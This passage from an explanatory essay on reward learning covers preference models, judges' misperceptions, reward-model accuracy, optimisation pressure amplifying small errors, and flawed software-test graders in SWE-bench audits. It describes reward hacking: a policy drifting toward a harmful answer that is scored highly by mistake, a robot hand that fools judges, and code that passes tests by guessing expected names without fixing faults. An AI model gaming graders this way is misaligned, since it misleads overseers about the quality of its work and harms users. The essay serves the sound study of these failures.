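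With about 18 to 90 preferences, rewards learned through regret led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned through partial return. With about 180 or more, both methods always succeeded. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help partial return, and without them its policies did worse than moving at random. The participants also knew the true rewards in advance, so the experiment tested how people compare segments and didn't test whether the method can discover what they value.

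### Separating goals from beliefs

A person can pick the worse segment because she is wrong about the environment. In an example from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, a robot has to reach a treasure quickly. A person who believes that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, may prefer a move to the left, which actually leads to a dead end. A learning algorithm that uses the correct map and assumes she is minimising regret can explain her choice only by inferring a large reward at the left edge, though she only wants the robot to reach the treasure.

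The bootstrapped return consists of a reward r for each step and a value V for the final state. The learning algorithm estimates both, so it can attribute a person's mistaken belief that the left edge leads to the treasure to V instead of r. Other comparisons then distinguish reward from value. If she valued the left edge itself, she would prefer a trip to the left and back over an equally long trip to the right and back. If she only thought the left edge led to the treasure, she would rate the two round trips equally, because neither ends at the left edge.

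The partial return model has no value function V to account for what people expect to happen after a segment, so those expectations end up in the learned reward r. The paper points to experiments from 2017 in which rewards learned this way seemed to include anticipated future rewards. This confuses means with ends, as the astronomers did when they kept calibrating their telescope for ever. A chess player may choose a segment in which her side captures the queen because the capture helps her win, but if the capture itself earns a large reward, a program may pursue queens even when doing so loses the game.

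The paper's alignment theorem assumes that some reward function expresses the person's ranking of lotteries over endless trajectories, with the discount factor approaching 1. It also assumes that she prefers one segment to another exactly when she prefers the lottery she imagines following from the first to the one she imagines following from the second. Her imagined future may be wrong, but its long-run pattern must not depend on where it starts. Then some pair (r, V) reproduces all her choices between segments, and the r in any such pair ranks lotteries as she does.

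This conclusion is much closer to the definition of outer alignment than a guarantee about the best policies would be. Choices between risk-free segments can settle preferences over lotteries partly because segments can be any length. Asking whether five rounds of one loop are better than two rounds of another reveals how the rewards trade off. Under the first assumption, the same trade-offs apply to choices involving risk, so the assumption excludes the passenger who wants the lowest average squared cost.

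The second assumption excludes some irreversible outcomes, so the theorem may not apply to car crashes. A person who thinks a wrecked car stays wrecked forever, while an undamaged one keeps driving, imagines two futures with different long-run patterns.

The bootstrapped model is still a sensible default where people may be misinformed. It recovers an aligned reward function even if people choose by partial return, because the learner can set V to zero, though the formal result needs an extra invented state and action to cover this case. It also works if people choose by regret, as long as they and the learner both have correct beliefs. A learner that assumes partial return or regret isn't guaranteed to recover an aligned reward function when people choose by bootstrapped return.

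### Judges who misperceive what happened

Human judges can be mistaken about what they have just seen, as well as about what will happen next. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it looked like a grasp, and the judges approved.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe each trajectory by its features, such as whether a hand holds a ball. They assume that the true return is the sum of a person's rewards for the features, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The person gives feedback based on the same rewards, but weighted by how strongly she believes each feature is present.

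Suppose the ball task has two features, "hand in front of the ball" and "ball grasped", and a real grasp has both. From the front camera, the judge always believes that she sees both, and she gives a score of 10. The two rewards must then add up to 10, but many pairs do:

| Reward for hand in front | Reward for grasp | True return of a real grasp | True return of a hand only in front |
|---|---|---|---|
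| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | −5 | 10 | 15 |

All three rows fit her feedback perfectly, but they disagree on whether a real grasp is better than, as good as or worse than a hand that grasps nothing. More feedback from the same camera won't help. A learner that ignores her beliefs and assigns each score to what really happened will give both outcomes 10.

A side camera would help. If it shows the judge that the hand is only in front of the ball, and the judge gives a score of 0, then the reward for having the hand in front of the ball must be 0 and the reward for a grasp must be 10. Lang and Forré show more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs across all observations linearly span the combinations of features possible in the environment.

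The learner has to know which features the judge uses and what she believes when she sees each video. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify this exactly for real people. They propose a broader model, perhaps built from the internal representations of a large AI model, that only has to be able to represent the judge's actual beliefs. They don't test this proposal. Until something like this works, improving what judges can see is a more dependable remedy than modelling their mistakes.

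### One score for one response

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A standard reward model processes the prompt and the whole response, then gives the response a single score, which is its output at the last token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that both training and later use discard the outputs at all the earlier tokens.

Developers set the problem up this way because reviewers judge complete responses, and because the response doesn't determine the next prompt in the standard arrangement. In the terms of reinforcement learning, the prompt is the state and the response is a single action, after which the run ends. Lambert adds that there is usually no discounting. (Process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, are an exception to the single score.)

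Such a reward function ranks responses to the same prompt by score, and lotteries over responses by average score. Its scores can't be reliably compared across prompts, because reviewers compare responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt therefore changes none of the predicted choices. Such a shift is as harmless as a difference between starting states, as long as the mix of prompts stays fixed.

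A more serious limit is that the score doesn't measure what happens after the reply. If a user asks for medical advice, the reviewer can only predict how the reply will affect her health. The reward model can therefore match the reviewer's ranking of replies perfectly and still not rank them by how well they work for the patient.

Adding up the same scores over a whole conversation creates another problem. Suppose one assistant solves the user's problem in one reply that scores 3, while another needs four replies that score 1 each. The totals are 3 and 4, so the slower assistant ranks higher. Subtracting 2 from every score changes the totals to 1 and −4, which reverses the order. Both sets of scores fit the reviewers' choices between single replies equally well. Those choices don't determine a discount factor either, as Knox and colleagues point out. A developer who wants to rank whole conversations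 therefore has to collect judgements about them.

### How closely learned rewards match people

The share of human choices that a reward model predicts correctly directly tests how it ranks answers, at least for certain outcomes. *DualEval* (2026) measured this share for two reward models, one proprietary and one public, on pairs where people clearly preferred one answer.

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
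|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Random guessing would score 50% on average, and usually between 43% and 57% on 195 pairs, so the public model did barely better than chance on coding. On the scale of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, 73.9% corresponds to about 0.48 and 57.3% to about 0.15. These figures exclude ties, where agreement may be harder. However, people disagree with one another, so even a perfect model of their preferences would score below 100%.

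Reward models for robots also match human judgements only partly. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) compared their outputs with human ratings on 1,000 test cases, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Its best model reached 0.42 when it scored one case at a time and 0.55 when it compared two. An earlier model reached 0.38 and 0.49, respectively.

A reward model can score well on a general test and still have particular faults. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines five models that scored between 83.2 and 95.0 on RewardBench, the standard test for reward models, to see whether strong models also have socially desirable preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, warns that high accuracy on new comparisons can hide systematic failure on some prompts or for a minority of reviewers.

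### Small average errors and large losses

A reward model's accuracy also depends on which answers people compared. Training a chatbot to score highly changes the answers it produces, and the reward model may be wrong about the new ones. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the usual measure of prediction error therefore doesn't match the purpose of the reward model, which needs to be accurate on the answers that training makes common.

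Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its starting point. With penalty strength β, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with high scores therefore become exponentially more common, including those scored highly by mistake.

Suppose 9,999 answers in 10,000 have a true value of 0 and a learned score of 0. The remaining answer is harmful, with a true value of −10, but the reward model gives it +10. The average error is 20/10,000, or 0.002 points, which looks excellent.

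| Policy | Share of harmful answers | Average learned score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| β = 2 | 1.5% | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| β = 1 | 69% | 6.9 | −6.9 |
| β = 0.5 | Almost 100% | 10.0 | −10.0 |

A smaller average error isn't enough to prevent this. If the harmful answer were a hundred times rarer, the average error would fall to 0.00002 points, but at β = 0.5 the harmful answer would still make up 99.8% of the answers. Fluri and colleagues have shown more generally that a low error on the training data doesn't necessarily limit the loss after optimisation. A strong enough penalty helps in this example, but the developer can't tell from the average error how strong it has to be.

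*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends using comparison data that cover the answers likely to appear after training, and checking the examples with extreme rewards. Checking extreme rewards would work well in this example because the one harmful answer has the highest score.

### Software tests as graders

For programming tasks, developers can compute the reward by running a set of tests. If a program earns 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of passing them all. This avoids the disagreements and misperceptions of human reviewers, but somebody still has to write the tests, and the tests can rank programs wrongly.

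Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 show how often this happens even in carefully prepared tests. Both examined benchmarks, which researchers use to evaluate finished models rather than train them, so the audits don't show that any model learned from these faults. But a training reward built from tests in the same way could have the same faults.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. Three experts had reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release. OpenAI picked out 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. These problems were not a random sample, but the faulty ones alone make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

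In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct program didn't need. One problem was to change a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description didn't mention, so a correct program that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one problem covered three faults in a mathematical function when the description covered only one.

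OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automated review with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. The engineers chose tests that check too little as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks. Such tests can pass an incomplete program.

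Demanding too much and checking too little can together put correct work below incorrect work. Suppose the tests for a task require an unstated function name and also miss one of the cases the program should handle:

| Program | Does what the programmer asked | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the expected name | Yes | 1 |
| Correct, with another name | Yes | 0 |
| Fails in the untested case, with the expected name | No | 1 |
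| No change at all | No | 0 |

The third program ranks above the second, and the second ties with doing nothing. If a developer trained a model on this reward, the model could earn more by guessing or remembering the expected name than by fixing the fault. OpenAI found something similar in evaluation, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, it recalled a parameter from a project's release notes. The tests required that parameter, but the description didn't.

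Developers can look for such errors before training by giving the grader programs whose quality they already know. They might submit a correct solution written in an unusual way, a deliberately incomplete solution, and the unchanged code. If the incomplete solution scores at least as high as the correct one, the tests need to be fixed. This is the same check as comparing the rewards for a crash and a parked car, but writing good examples takes more effort than adding up a few rewards.

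Even tests that perfectly separate correct programs from incorrect ones give only two rewards. A program that stops with a harmless error message and one that deletes the user's files both earn 0, so the reward function ranks a 60% chance of success with a 40% chance of deleted files above a 59% chance of success with a 41% chance of an error message. Almost any user would choose the second, so the developer has to measure the damage separately and subtract it from the reward.
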